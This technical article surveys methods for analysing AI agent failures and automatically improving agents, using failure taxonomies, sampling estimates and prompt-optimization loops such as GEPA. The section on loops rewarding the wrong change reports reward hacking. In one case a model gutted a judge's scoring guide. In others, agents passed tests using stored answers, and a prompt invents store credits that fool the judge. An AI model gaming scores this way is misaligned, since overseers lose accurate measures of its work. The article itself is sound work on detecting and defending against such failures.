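*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaMAST, a system that writes a new failure taxonomy for each agent. It starts with only three headings: failures of the system as a whole, failures of a role within it, and failures of subject knowledge. For the shop, examples might be a conversation that stops halfway, a checking step that approves every refund, and a miscounted return period.

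A language model reads a sample of transcripts to identify the subject's terms and the agent system's roles. Ordinary code flags loops, refusals and tool errors. The model then proposes failure types under each heading in two passes, merges duplicates and removes types without supporting evidence. This takes at least 17 calls when all three headings apply. Across 203 taxonomies, the median number of types fell from 24 in the first draft to 20 in the final one.

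AdaMAST then tests the draft taxonomy on transcripts it hasn't used. Four language models label five transcripts, reconcile the errors they found and discuss the labels. AdaMAST accepts the taxonomy when the average kappa between pairs of models is at least 0.75 for the broad headings and coverage is at least 70%. Otherwise, it merges, adds or relabels types and tries again, for up to five rounds.

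Cemri and colleagues point out that this shows models can apply the taxonomy consistently, not that the taxonomy is correct. Four models that made the same mistake would still pass the test. The test is also small. Even after all five rounds, it covers only 25 transcripts, so a failure type that occurs in 4% of transcripts has a 36% chance of never appearing.

They therefore compared AdaMAST's labels with human ones on TRAIL, a set of 117 agent transcripts that four software engineering experts had labeled using 20 handwritten categories. The same four models labeled the transcripts twice with the same prompts, once using TRAIL's categories and once using 29 that AdaMAST had written. Agreement with the experts was 0.516 with TRAIL's categories and 0.682 with AdaMAST's.

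Those figures cover only three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system errors). For the 20 narrower categories, agreement was about 0.34 even after the models had quoted evidence and discussed their labels. The result also depends on how the four models' labels are combined. The 0.682 comes from counting a label if at least one model assigned it. It fell to 0.500 if two models had to agree and to 0.307 if three did. The two-model figure rose to 0.725 after the models quoted evidence and discussed their labels for one round. An AdaMAST taxonomy can therefore show roughly where an agent's problems lie, but a count for one narrow failure type needs checking by hand.

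The shop couldn't rely on another agent's taxonomy alone. Cemri and colleagues compared taxonomies for six kinds of task and found that any two shared an average of only 14% of their combined failure types. When they reduced each taxonomy to general failures, such as looping or running out of context, the overlap rose to 50%. A standard list can therefore provide the general categories, but most of the specific types have to come from the agent's own transcripts.

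Applying a finished taxonomy too readily can also mislead a model. In another experiment, two open models had to predict whether an agent had solved a mathematics problem. Their accuracy fell by 13 to 24 points when they first had to check the agent's work against every failure type, because they found real flaws in successful runs and predicted failure. Most of the successful debates in Pitre and colleagues' study contained errors, which suggests that this problem is common.

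### Sorting steps without a large model

Reading every transcript with a language model becomes expensive when agents produce millions of steps. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that sorts individual steps, such as a message, a tool call or a tool's result, mostly with cheaper methods. The table uses examples from the shop to compare the system's three sorting methods with a large language model.

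| Method | Cost per step | After a change to the categories | Example of a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Low, paid once | Cheap | Messages similar to other messages about store credit |
| Text patterns | None | Cheap | Messages that contain "store credit" |
| Decision model | Medium | Rerun the model | Messages that promise a credit the shop doesn't offer |
| Large language model | High | Rerun the model | The same definition |

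In the simplest version, an algorithm divides the embeddings into clusters and a language model names each cluster from a small sample of its steps. The number of model calls depends on the number of clusters, so adding a million steps need not increase it. In a more complex version, a coding agent inspects the clusters, splits or merges them, and adds text patterns.

Embeddings measure similarity, so they can miss a serious failure that looks very similar to correct behavior. A message offering a real store credit and one offering an invented credit would probably land in the same cluster. A decision model could separate them if it also had the list of real credits. Dar calls that part of Taxi experimental and hasn't tested it end to end.

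Taxi sorts steps from successful runs as well as failed ones, so it can expose waste that a judge would pass, such as an agent looking up the same order three times in every conversation. Once each step has a category, a developer can also count sequences, like how often the agent issues a refund without first checking identity. But the categories can become outdated, because the simple version assigns each step in a new transcript to the nearest existing cluster, even if the agent has started doing something new.

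Bloom's meta-judge writes its report from the judge's scores and summaries, without clustering. This is convenient when a developer is studying a single behavior, as Bloom's users are. However, the meta-judge can miss failures that the summaries omit. If a summary mentions that the refund agent politely refused but leaves out the reason the agent invented, the meta-judge can't detect the fabrication. Gupta and colleagues compared scores for individual transcripts with human labels on 40 transcripts, so their comparison doesn't show how accurate the meta-judge's report is.

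To track a pattern across releases, a developer would also have to turn the report's description into a definition that a judge can apply. AdaMAST and Taxi produce reusable categories from the start.

### Failures that never reach the analyst

A stronger analyst can't describe a failure that is missing from its input. If a failure occurs in a share r of transcripts and the labeler catches it with probability TPR, the chance that a random sample of n transcripts yields at least one labeled example is

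1 − (1 − r × TPR)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in 1% of transcripts, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. If the labeler misses half of the examples, the chance of catching at least one falls to 78%. Restoring it to 95% would take about 600 transcripts.

One example is rarely enough to establish a pattern. If the analyst needs three, the probability of finding them in a sample of 300 is 58% with a perfect labeler and 19% with one that misses half the examples. A cheap labeler's errors therefore affect the search for rare patterns much more than the search for single examples.

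The formula assumes that the labeler misses examples at random. If it can't recognize an invented store credit at all, TPR is zero for that failure and a larger sample won't help. The formula also assumes that the transcripts are independent, but the shop runs each scenario five times, so 300 transcripts may cover only 60 scenarios. If a failure occurs every time in 1% of scenarios and never in the others, the sample has only a 45% chance of including it.

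Pitre and colleagues measured how quickly the labels in a taxonomy appear as more failures are sampled. They drew random samples from their 3,211 failed debates and counted how many of the 26 narrowest labels appeared.

| Failed runs in the sample | Share of the 26 labels found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |

Fifty runs were also enough to find all of the broader categories. One of the rarest labels, for misreading a tool's output or other evidence, applied to only 14 debates. A sample of 50 has about a 20% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 500 has about a 91% chance. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are measured against the full taxonomy of 26 labels, which omits any kind of failure that the cheap models never noticed.

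For the shop, 120 failures should be enough to find the common patterns, but rare ones could matter more. An agent that reveals another customer's address once in 1,000 conversations has a worse problem than one that is often too wordy. The developers should write a separate check for any failure they can't tolerate, instead of waiting for the analyst to find it.

They can also give the analyst some conversations that the judge passed. In the earlier example, a judge with a TPR of 80% passed 875 conversations, 20 of which were failures. A random sample of 100 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of those failures. Astra could read the sample for $1.60, at roughly 2,000 tokens per conversation. The analyst would then be judging some conversations itself, and a person should confirm any failure it reports.

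### When a longer pipeline gives a worse answer

Passing the output of one model to another can add errors as well as information. *Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026) describes a PayPal system that predicts how people will react to a product or policy change. The system has a chain of roles similar to those in automated evaluation, though it doesn't evaluate AI agents. Models extract facts from documents, create simulated members of the public and let them interact. Another model then reads the results and recommends a decision.

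Khedar and colleagues tested Augur on 50 real decisions, such as Apple's removal of the headphone jack from the iPhone 7. For each one, it had to choose which of five outcomes had followed: the company launched the change as announced, revised it, delayed it, applied different rules to different groups, or kept it with concessions. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The full pipeline was right in 40% of cases when Claude Opus 4.8 filled every role and in 36% when GPT-5.2 did. When Augur assigned different models to different stages, accuracy fell to 14%. The best system that performed only the final stage, a fine-tuned open model, scored 62%. All three full pipelines were too pessimistic, choosing "kept with concessions" in 62% to 80% of cases, though it was correct in only 20%.

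This doesn't prove that simulation made the verdicts worse. The 62% came from a different model, which its developers had trained on the system's own output format. When Opus and GPT-5.2 performed only the final stage, they scored 44% and 38%, which was only two cases and one case better, respectively, than their full pipelines, and their input still seems to have included simulated reactions. Khedar and colleagues also assigned the correct answers themselves in a single pass, with help from Opus 4.8.

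A more direct test compared four models with and without the simulated reactions. The reactions raised accuracy by 5.5 points on average, slightly less than the six-point minimum Khedar and colleagues had set in advance for a useful effect. GPT-5.2 gained 20 points and Opus lost four. On average, then, the reactions had no clear effect, though they may help some models.

The 14% result is harder to dismiss because the pipeline that produced it is close to the common design. It used Claude Sonnet 5, from a cheaper line of models, for extraction and simulation, GPT-5.2 as a critic, and Opus for the final report. It got 7 of 50 cases right, while the pipeline that used Opus throughout got 20. Khedar and colleagues didn't change one role at a time, so the cause could be Sonnet, the critic or a fault in how the stages fitted together. A developer who splits the roles should test the whole pipeline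 on cases with known answers, even if each model did well separately.

Changing the prompt had a larger and clearer effect than the simulation. The original prompt didn't define the five outcomes. Adding definitions raised final-stage accuracy from 46% to 80% for Sonnet 5, from 44% to 68% for Opus 4.8, and from 38% to 66% for GPT-5.2. A developer whose analyst keeps choosing the wrong category should improve the definitions before paying for a better model.

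### How strong the analyst has to be

There is little evidence that an analyst needs a strong model. GPT-5.4-mini wrote AdaMAST's taxonomies, and Pitre and colleagues built theirs with models that were no stronger. Ho and colleagues used a stronger model for the summaries, and Shaked and Nagisetty used one throughout. But none of these experiments had a strong and a cheap analyst build taxonomies from the same human-labeled failures.

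The closest comparison is AdaMAST's test on TRAIL, but that test covers models used as labelers. This table shows each model's agreement (kappa) with the experts after the models had quoted evidence and discussed their labels.

| Labeler | Three broad areas | 20 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.744 | 0.334 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.676 | 0.308 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.625 | 0.317 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.542 | 0.301 |

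Opus had the highest agreement on both measures, but GPT-5.4-mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 on the broad areas. The comparison is less informative because GPT-5.4-mini could adopt a stronger model's label after seeing its argument in the discussion. Applying an existing category is also easier than inventing a useful one, so the gap between models could be larger when they have to invent the categories.

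A direct test would start with transcripts in which experts have already labeled the failures. A strong model and a cheap model would each write a taxonomy of failures from the same half of the transcripts, without seeing the labels. The same labeler would then apply both taxonomies to the other half, and the developer would compare the results with the experts' labels. Using the same labeler would keep the quality of the taxonomy separate from the quality of the labeling.

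More simply, the shop can have both analysts read the same 120 failures, which costs $2.28 for one and about three cents for the other. An expert who doesn't know which model wrote which report can then check whether the quoted evidence supports each claimed cause. Both costs are small, so the bigger concern is whether a cheap labeler has removed evidence that the analyst needs.

### Why people should read transcripts first

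Husain and Shankar recommend that an expert read transcripts, starting with at least 100, before the developer builds any judges. The expert writes a free-form note about the first thing that went wrong in each one, since later errors may only be consequences of it. A language model can then help group the notes into a failure taxonomy. The expert keeps reading until new transcripts stop revealing new kinds of failure.

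An expert knows things that the written policy leaves out. The shop's staff may routinely accept late returns when a courier has lost a parcel, so a refund that looks like a violation to the analyst could be correct. An expert may also see that no real customer would write what the simulator wrote, in which case the scenario needs fixing instead of the agent. Reading transcripts can also change the criteria, because people often work out what they want from an agent only after seeing it do something they don't want.

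People can independently check a model's failure categories by describing the failures before they see the categories. Pitre and colleagues had three annotators describe what went wrong in each of 200 failed debates, without showing them the taxonomy. Of the errors the annotators identified, 98.1% fitted a broad category and 93.4% fitted a narrow one. The other 6.6% are the most useful to a developer because they are failures that the narrow labels don't cover. Annotators who had seen the taxonomy first might have assigned those errors to the nearest label.

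The annotators then assigned the taxonomy's labels to the same debates. Pitre and colleagues compared the automatic labels with the final human ones using an F1 score, which balances missed labels against false ones and is 1 for a perfect match. The score was 0.91 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the narrow ones. Cheap models can therefore do much of the labeling once the categories are sound.

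People are by far the most expensive readers in the pipeline. An expert who spends three minutes on each transcript needs five hours to read 100. If the expert's time costs $50 an hour, that is $250, more than 100 times the price of the strong analyst's call. A sample of 100 has only a 63% chance of including a failure that occurs in 1% of conversations. Even if the last 50 transcripts revealed nothing new, an undiscovered type of failure could occur in almost 6% of conversations.

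The shop could therefore have an expert read 50 conversations the judge flagged and 50 it passed, while the analyst reads all 120 failures without seeing the expert's notes. If a note fits none of the analyst's categories, the developers should look for similar cases among the remaining transcripts. If a category matches none of the notes, the expert should read the conversations the analyst cited for it, and nobody should change the agent until then.

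## Using the analysis to improve the system

Once the shop's developers trust the analyst's categories, they can fix the agent. They might add an instruction that the 30 days run from the delivery date, then repeat the refund test to see if the failure rate falls. A program can also automate this cycle. It runs the target, has the judge score the conversations, has a model diagnose the failures and rewrite the prompt or code, and tests the new version. If the score improves, it keeps the change and starts again.

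The choice of model for each role matters more in such a loop, because each proposed change needs many rollouts and judgments but only one diagnosis. Suppose the loop tests 30 prompts on 200 conversations each. At the earlier prices, the target costs $1,575 for those 6,000 conversations. The simulator and judge together cost $57 if both use the cheap model and $4,560 if both use the strong one. If each diagnosis takes 50,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens, the 30 diagnoses together cost about $16 with the strong model and 20 cents with the cheap one.

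### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a loop of this kind that later studies often use as a baseline. The name is short for "Genetic-Pareto". The developer supplies a starting prompt and two sets of tasks, one for training and one for validation. GEPA scores the starting prompt on every validation task, then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool of those it has kept so far.
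2. The target attempts a small batch of training tasks with that prompt. Agrawal and colleagues used three tasks.
3. The evaluation code returns a score for each task and an explanation in words, such as a compiler error or a list of documents the system failed to find.
4. A model called the *reflector* reads the prompt, the record of each attempt, the scores and the explanations, and writes a new prompt.
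5. The target attempts the same three tasks with the new prompt. If the average score is no higher, GEPA discards the prompt.
6. Otherwise the new prompt joins the pool, and the target attempts every validation task with it.

When the rollout budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score. If a system has several prompts, GEPA revises one at a time.

The reflector does the analyst's job and also writes the fix. Suppose a batch includes the headphones case and the agent wrongly gives a refund. The reflector can learn little from a score of zero, but an explanation that the agent counted from the last tracking update instead of the delivery date suggests what to change.

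A batch of three is a weak test. If an agent fails at random in 10% of its rollouts, a new prompt that changes nothing still beats the old one about a fifth of the time. The validation set is meant to catch these false improvements, but each one uses a full round of validation.

Step 1 determines which prompts GEPA develops further. GEPA considers only prompts that have the top score, or share it, on at least one validation task. It drops a prompt if another scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. It then picks one of the remaining prompts at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which that prompt has the top score. Suppose one refund prompt is best overall and another is worse overall but better at refusing persistent customers. GEPA will sometimes build on the second prompt, so the search doesn't lose what that prompt does well.

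Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four benchmarks with the small open model Qwen3-8B. With the rule, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when it always revised the best prompt and 5.1 when it kept the top four prompts.

Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average from 45.2% to 54.9%. A reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights reached 48.9% with 24,000 rollouts per benchmark. GEPA used 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts and only 17 to 90 calls to the reflector. On the fact-checking benchmark HoVer, it used about 140 rollouts for each reflection.

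### Whether the reflector has to be stronger

In the original experiments, the reflector was no stronger than the target, because Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 mini each rewrote their own prompts. GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose by 12.2 points. Even a small model can therefore make useful revisions, at least on tasks with clear feedback, though none of the six benchmarks involved a simulated customer.

The prompts that Qwen3-8B wrote for itself also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, with no further changes. This suggests a way to spend less on the target, which is usually the largest cost when the simulator and judge are cheap. The shop could search for better prompts with a cheaper model playing the agent, but it would still need to test the most promising ones on the real agent because some gains may not carry over.

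*P²O* (2026) combines prompt rewriting with training of the target's weights. In one experiment that changed only the reflector, the target, Qwen3-4B, either rewrote its own prompts or had the much stronger Kimi-K2 rewrite them. Kimi-K2's prompts scored better on difficult problems after the first round, but the final trained model was worse. The paper's proposed explanation is that training must teach the target to behave the same way without the prompt, and the small model couldn't absorb the behavior that Kimi-K2's prompts produced. The shop would keep its new prompt in place, so the first result is more relevant to it and favors a strong reflector.

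Limiting the length of the reflector's output is a poor way to save money. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) limited a Qwen3-8B reflector to 2,000 tokens, which lowered scores on unseen tasks by an average of 3.5 points across four benchmarks. The limit cut off 61 proposals, and GEPA accepted none of them.

A loop can also use two models to propose changes. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which evolves computer programs, uses the lighter Gemini Flash to propose many changes and the more capable Gemini Pro for steps where quality is critical. The combination did better than either model alone.

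In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, Yuan and Qian (2026) used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the target and the stronger GPT-5.5 as the optimizer. Their system, Forge, raised the average score on eight benchmarks by 16.5 points over the starting prompts and beat GEPA and two other methods by 4.9 to 8.8 points. Yuan and Qian didn't test a weaker optimizer, so it is unclear how much GPT-5.5's strength contributed.

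When validation scores stop rising, Forge also has the strong model, its optimizer, use recurring failures to write four kinds of new training cases. For the shop's 30-day rule, these might be another late return, a return on day 20 that the agent should accept, a return on exactly day 30, and a late return in which the customer mentions several dates. Cases like the day-20 and day-30 returns discourage a crude fix such as refusing every refund. A separate checking step rejects invalid cases.

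### When GEPA helps and what validation costs

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) paired a strong reflector, Claude Opus 4.8, with two cheaper targets, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On 250 unseen mathematics problems, GEPA raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%. On 500 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents, GEPA helped neither model, and for Qwen it returned the one-line prompt it had started with.

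Agrawal and colleagues had gained 20 points on HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B. Their older, smaller model had to search for documents in several steps, while the newer models received the relevant passages with the question and already did well. A strong reflector can't add much if something other than the prompt limits the target model. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) similarly found that prompt changes did not fail purely at random, and that failure depended on how well the type of edit suited the task.

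Some of DeepSeek's improvement in mathematics came from matching the answer checker's format rather than from better mathematics. The new prompt included instructions to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in a particular form. These instructions are harmless when users want that format.

Longer prompts also cost more to run. Qwen's new mathematics prompt raised total token use per answer by 63%, even though the answers became shorter. An extra 1,000 prompt tokens would add about three cents to the cost of each refund conversation at full price, because the agent processes them in all 15 of its calls.

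GEPA uses most of its evaluations for validation. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, built a pool of 100 prompts using only small tests, then ran 20 of them on the full validation set. With 300 validation tasks, that took 6,000 evaluations, compared with 9,000 for a GEPA run with 30 full validations. In both methods, the same small model solved the tasks and rewrote the prompts.

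GEPA beat the starting prompt in only five of ten comparisons. Zhou and Cheng's method beat the starting prompt in all ten when a small predictor chose which prompts to validate, and in eight when the choice was random. Zhou and Cheng didn't equalize the total cost of the two methods. For the shop, validating 20 prompts instead of 30 on 200 conversations each would save about $544, far more than the $16 cost of having the strong model do all 30 diagnoses.

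Validating many prompts on the same tasks also rewards luck. Giummarra and colleagues give a rough formula for how much the best of k prompts will appear to improve when none is really better:

expected false gain ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here n is the number of validation tasks and σ is the standard deviation of the score differences between a new prompt and the original. For a pass-or-fail test in which 9% of the outcomes differ, σ is about 0.3. With 200 conversations and 30 prompts, the false gain is about 5.5 percentage points. The formula overestimates somewhat, and a more exact calculation for 30 independent prompts gives 4.3 points. A drop in the measured failure rate from 12.5% to 8% could therefore be luck.

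Such gains can disappear or reverse on new tasks. SkillOpt, another optimizer in the same study, raised Qwen's HotpotQA score by 15.6 points on the tasks used for selection but lowered it by 3.2 points on unseen ones. A program scored every answer, so a perfectly consistent judge wouldn't have prevented the drop.

### Named failures instead of free-form criticism

The form of the diagnosis can also matter. Cemri and colleagues added AdaMAST's failure taxonomies to AdaEvolve, a system that improves an agent by rewriting its code. Normally, a model in AdaEvolve writes free-form comments on what went wrong. With AdaMAST, it identifies failures from the taxonomy, quotes evidence and notes patterns across problems. Both versions used GPT-5.4-mini for every role.

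| Benchmark | Test problems | Runs | Free-form diagnosis | Coded diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-CS (programming) | 132 | 1 | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 655 | 1 | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (science) | 40 | 2 | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| TheoremQA (mathematics) | 30 | 4 | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| DROP (reasoning about text) | 30 | 5 | 88.2% | 91.7% |

Using the coded diagnoses led to higher scores on all five benchmarks, but three of the test sets are very small. The lead on MMLU-Pro is three problems out of 40. OlympiadBench gives the most precise estimate, although another run of the search could have produced a different agent. On that benchmark, using a general list of 14 failure types resulted in a score of 89.5%, so the agent-specific taxonomy accounted for 2.4 of the four points gained.

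In the OlympiadBench run, one diagnosis was that the agent combined conflicting answers badly. The next version used its checking step to rank the answers instead of just accepting or rejecting them, and its score on the development problems rose from 0.50 to 0.55.

Taxonomies also helped agents correct themselves while working. On 50 software repair tasks, SWE-agent solved 50% without added reflection, 60% with free-form reflection, 68% with the general taxonomy and 70% with its own, a difference of one task between the last two. Over three runs, Claude Code solved 64.0% without a taxonomy, 67.3% with the general one and 70.7% with the specific one.

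A taxonomy can also help choose among finished attempts. Cemri and colleagues had GPT-5.4 pick one of five attempts at each task in a test of command-line work. Picking by criteria based on the taxonomy raised three agents' success rates by 8 to 15 points over their average attempt. Picking by the general list came within 1.1 to 4.5 points of that, so a developer who can't afford to build a taxonomy could get much of the benefit from a general list.

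### One model in every role

OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) gives a worked example using a financial agent that examines a fictional company before an acquisition. After the agent runs five times, people and a model comment on the transcripts, and a model turns the comments into repeatable tests. A tool called HALO then reads the transcripts, comments and test results and ranks possible changes to the agent's instructions, tools and checks. The output is a set of instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI suggests that a developer review Codex's changes at first and automate more of the process as the tests prove trustworthy.

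The code has separate model settings for the agent, the analysis, the test writing, the judge and HALO. All five default to GPT-5.5, but according to a comment in the code, users can choose cheaper models for part of the loop. With only five conversations, this would save little money.

The test-writing, judge and HALO settings copy the analysis setting unless the developer sets them separately. A developer who upgrades only the analysis setting therefore also changes the judge, and the new scores are no longer comparable with the old ones. Also, if one model fills every role and misses a failure during analysis, it may not write a test for that failure or catch it when judging.

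### When the loop rewards the wrong change

A loop that tries many changes and keeps those that score best tends to keep changes that benefit from mistakes in its own scoring. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several cases from months of running such loops on contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. In one, a model that was rewriting a judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to the reference scores replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning usable scores, so the software recorded a default of 3 out of 5 every time. These defaults happened to be closer to the reference scores on average, so the error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the broken prompt.

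In another case, agents found stored answers and passed every test, although their true success rate was 68%. An incorrect label also led a loop to delete correct compliance rules. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt change that raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at finding defects. These are one engineer's reports on small test sets, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

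The same thing could happen to the refund agent. Suppose it fails in 10% of conversations, and the judge has a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 95%. The loop tests two changes. One clarifies the date rule and cuts the true failure rate to 8%. The other adds an instruction to cite a policy and offer a goodwill gesture whenever the agent refuses a refund.

With the goodwill rule, simulated customers accept the offer and leave, so ordinary failures fall to 3%. But in another 15% of conversations, the agent promises a store credit that doesn't exist. The official-sounding wording misleads the judge, which catches only 10% of these promises. It reports a failure rate of

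0.03 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.82 × 0.05 = 8.0%

The last column of the table shows a second judge that catches 70% of the invented credits and is otherwise identical.

| Prompt | True failure rate | Loop's judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Clearer date rule | 8% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Goodwill rule | 18% | 8.0% | 17.0% |

The loop picks the goodwill rule, which nearly doubles the true failure rate. Correcting the 8.0% with the judge's old error rates makes the estimate worse, lowering it to 4%. The judge's TPR was 80% on the old failures, but it misses most of the failures that the new prompt produces.

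A real customer might ask how to spend the credit, which would reveal that it doesn't exist. The simulated customers leave too early to ask, so the loop favors a prompt that works only on them. Training can similarly reinforce behavior that suits a flawed simulator.

Not every blind spot leads to this problem. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports that when a small model was trained against judges, exploitation depended both on how often the judge accepted a trick and on how readily the model produced it.

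### Testing the winner

The shop should set aside some scenarios before the loop starts and use them only for a final test. These should cover different situations from the training scenarios, since a reworded headphones case would reveal little. The developers then run the original prompt and the winning prompt on the reserved scenarios, using a judge from a different vendor and preferably a different simulator.

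With 200 conversations per prompt, the margin of error for the difference would be about 7 points, too large to detect the 4.5-point gap in the second judge's results. With 1,000 per prompt, it would be about 3 points. The target and a cheap simulator would cost about $534 for both prompts, and a strong judge would add $760 at full price.

A second judge might miss the same failures as the first, so a person should also read some of the conversations that passed. In the example, about 15% of the conversations that the loop's judge passes under the goodwill rule are failures, so a random sample of 50 would contain about eight failures. Reading the sample would take about two and a half hours.

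Someone should also read the winning prompt, because anyone who knows that the shop has no goodwill gestures to offer would be worried by an instruction to offer them. But a prompt can look harmless and still do damage. When Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for bad prompts, it added a few facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins to an ordinary instruction. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the answer template instead of filling it in.

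Wahi recommends further safeguards inside the loop. The model that writes a change can't apply it or run the tests, and a failed code check overrides a model's approval. For the shop, code could reject any prompt under which the agent offers a credit missing from the database, whatever the judge's score. Wahi also plants test cases that an agent can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. For example, a test case might require an order number that exists only in the answer file.

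The final test is fully independent only the first time developers use it. If the winning prompt fails and they use those conversations to improve the next prompt, the scenarios have become training data, and they need new scenarios to test the next winner.
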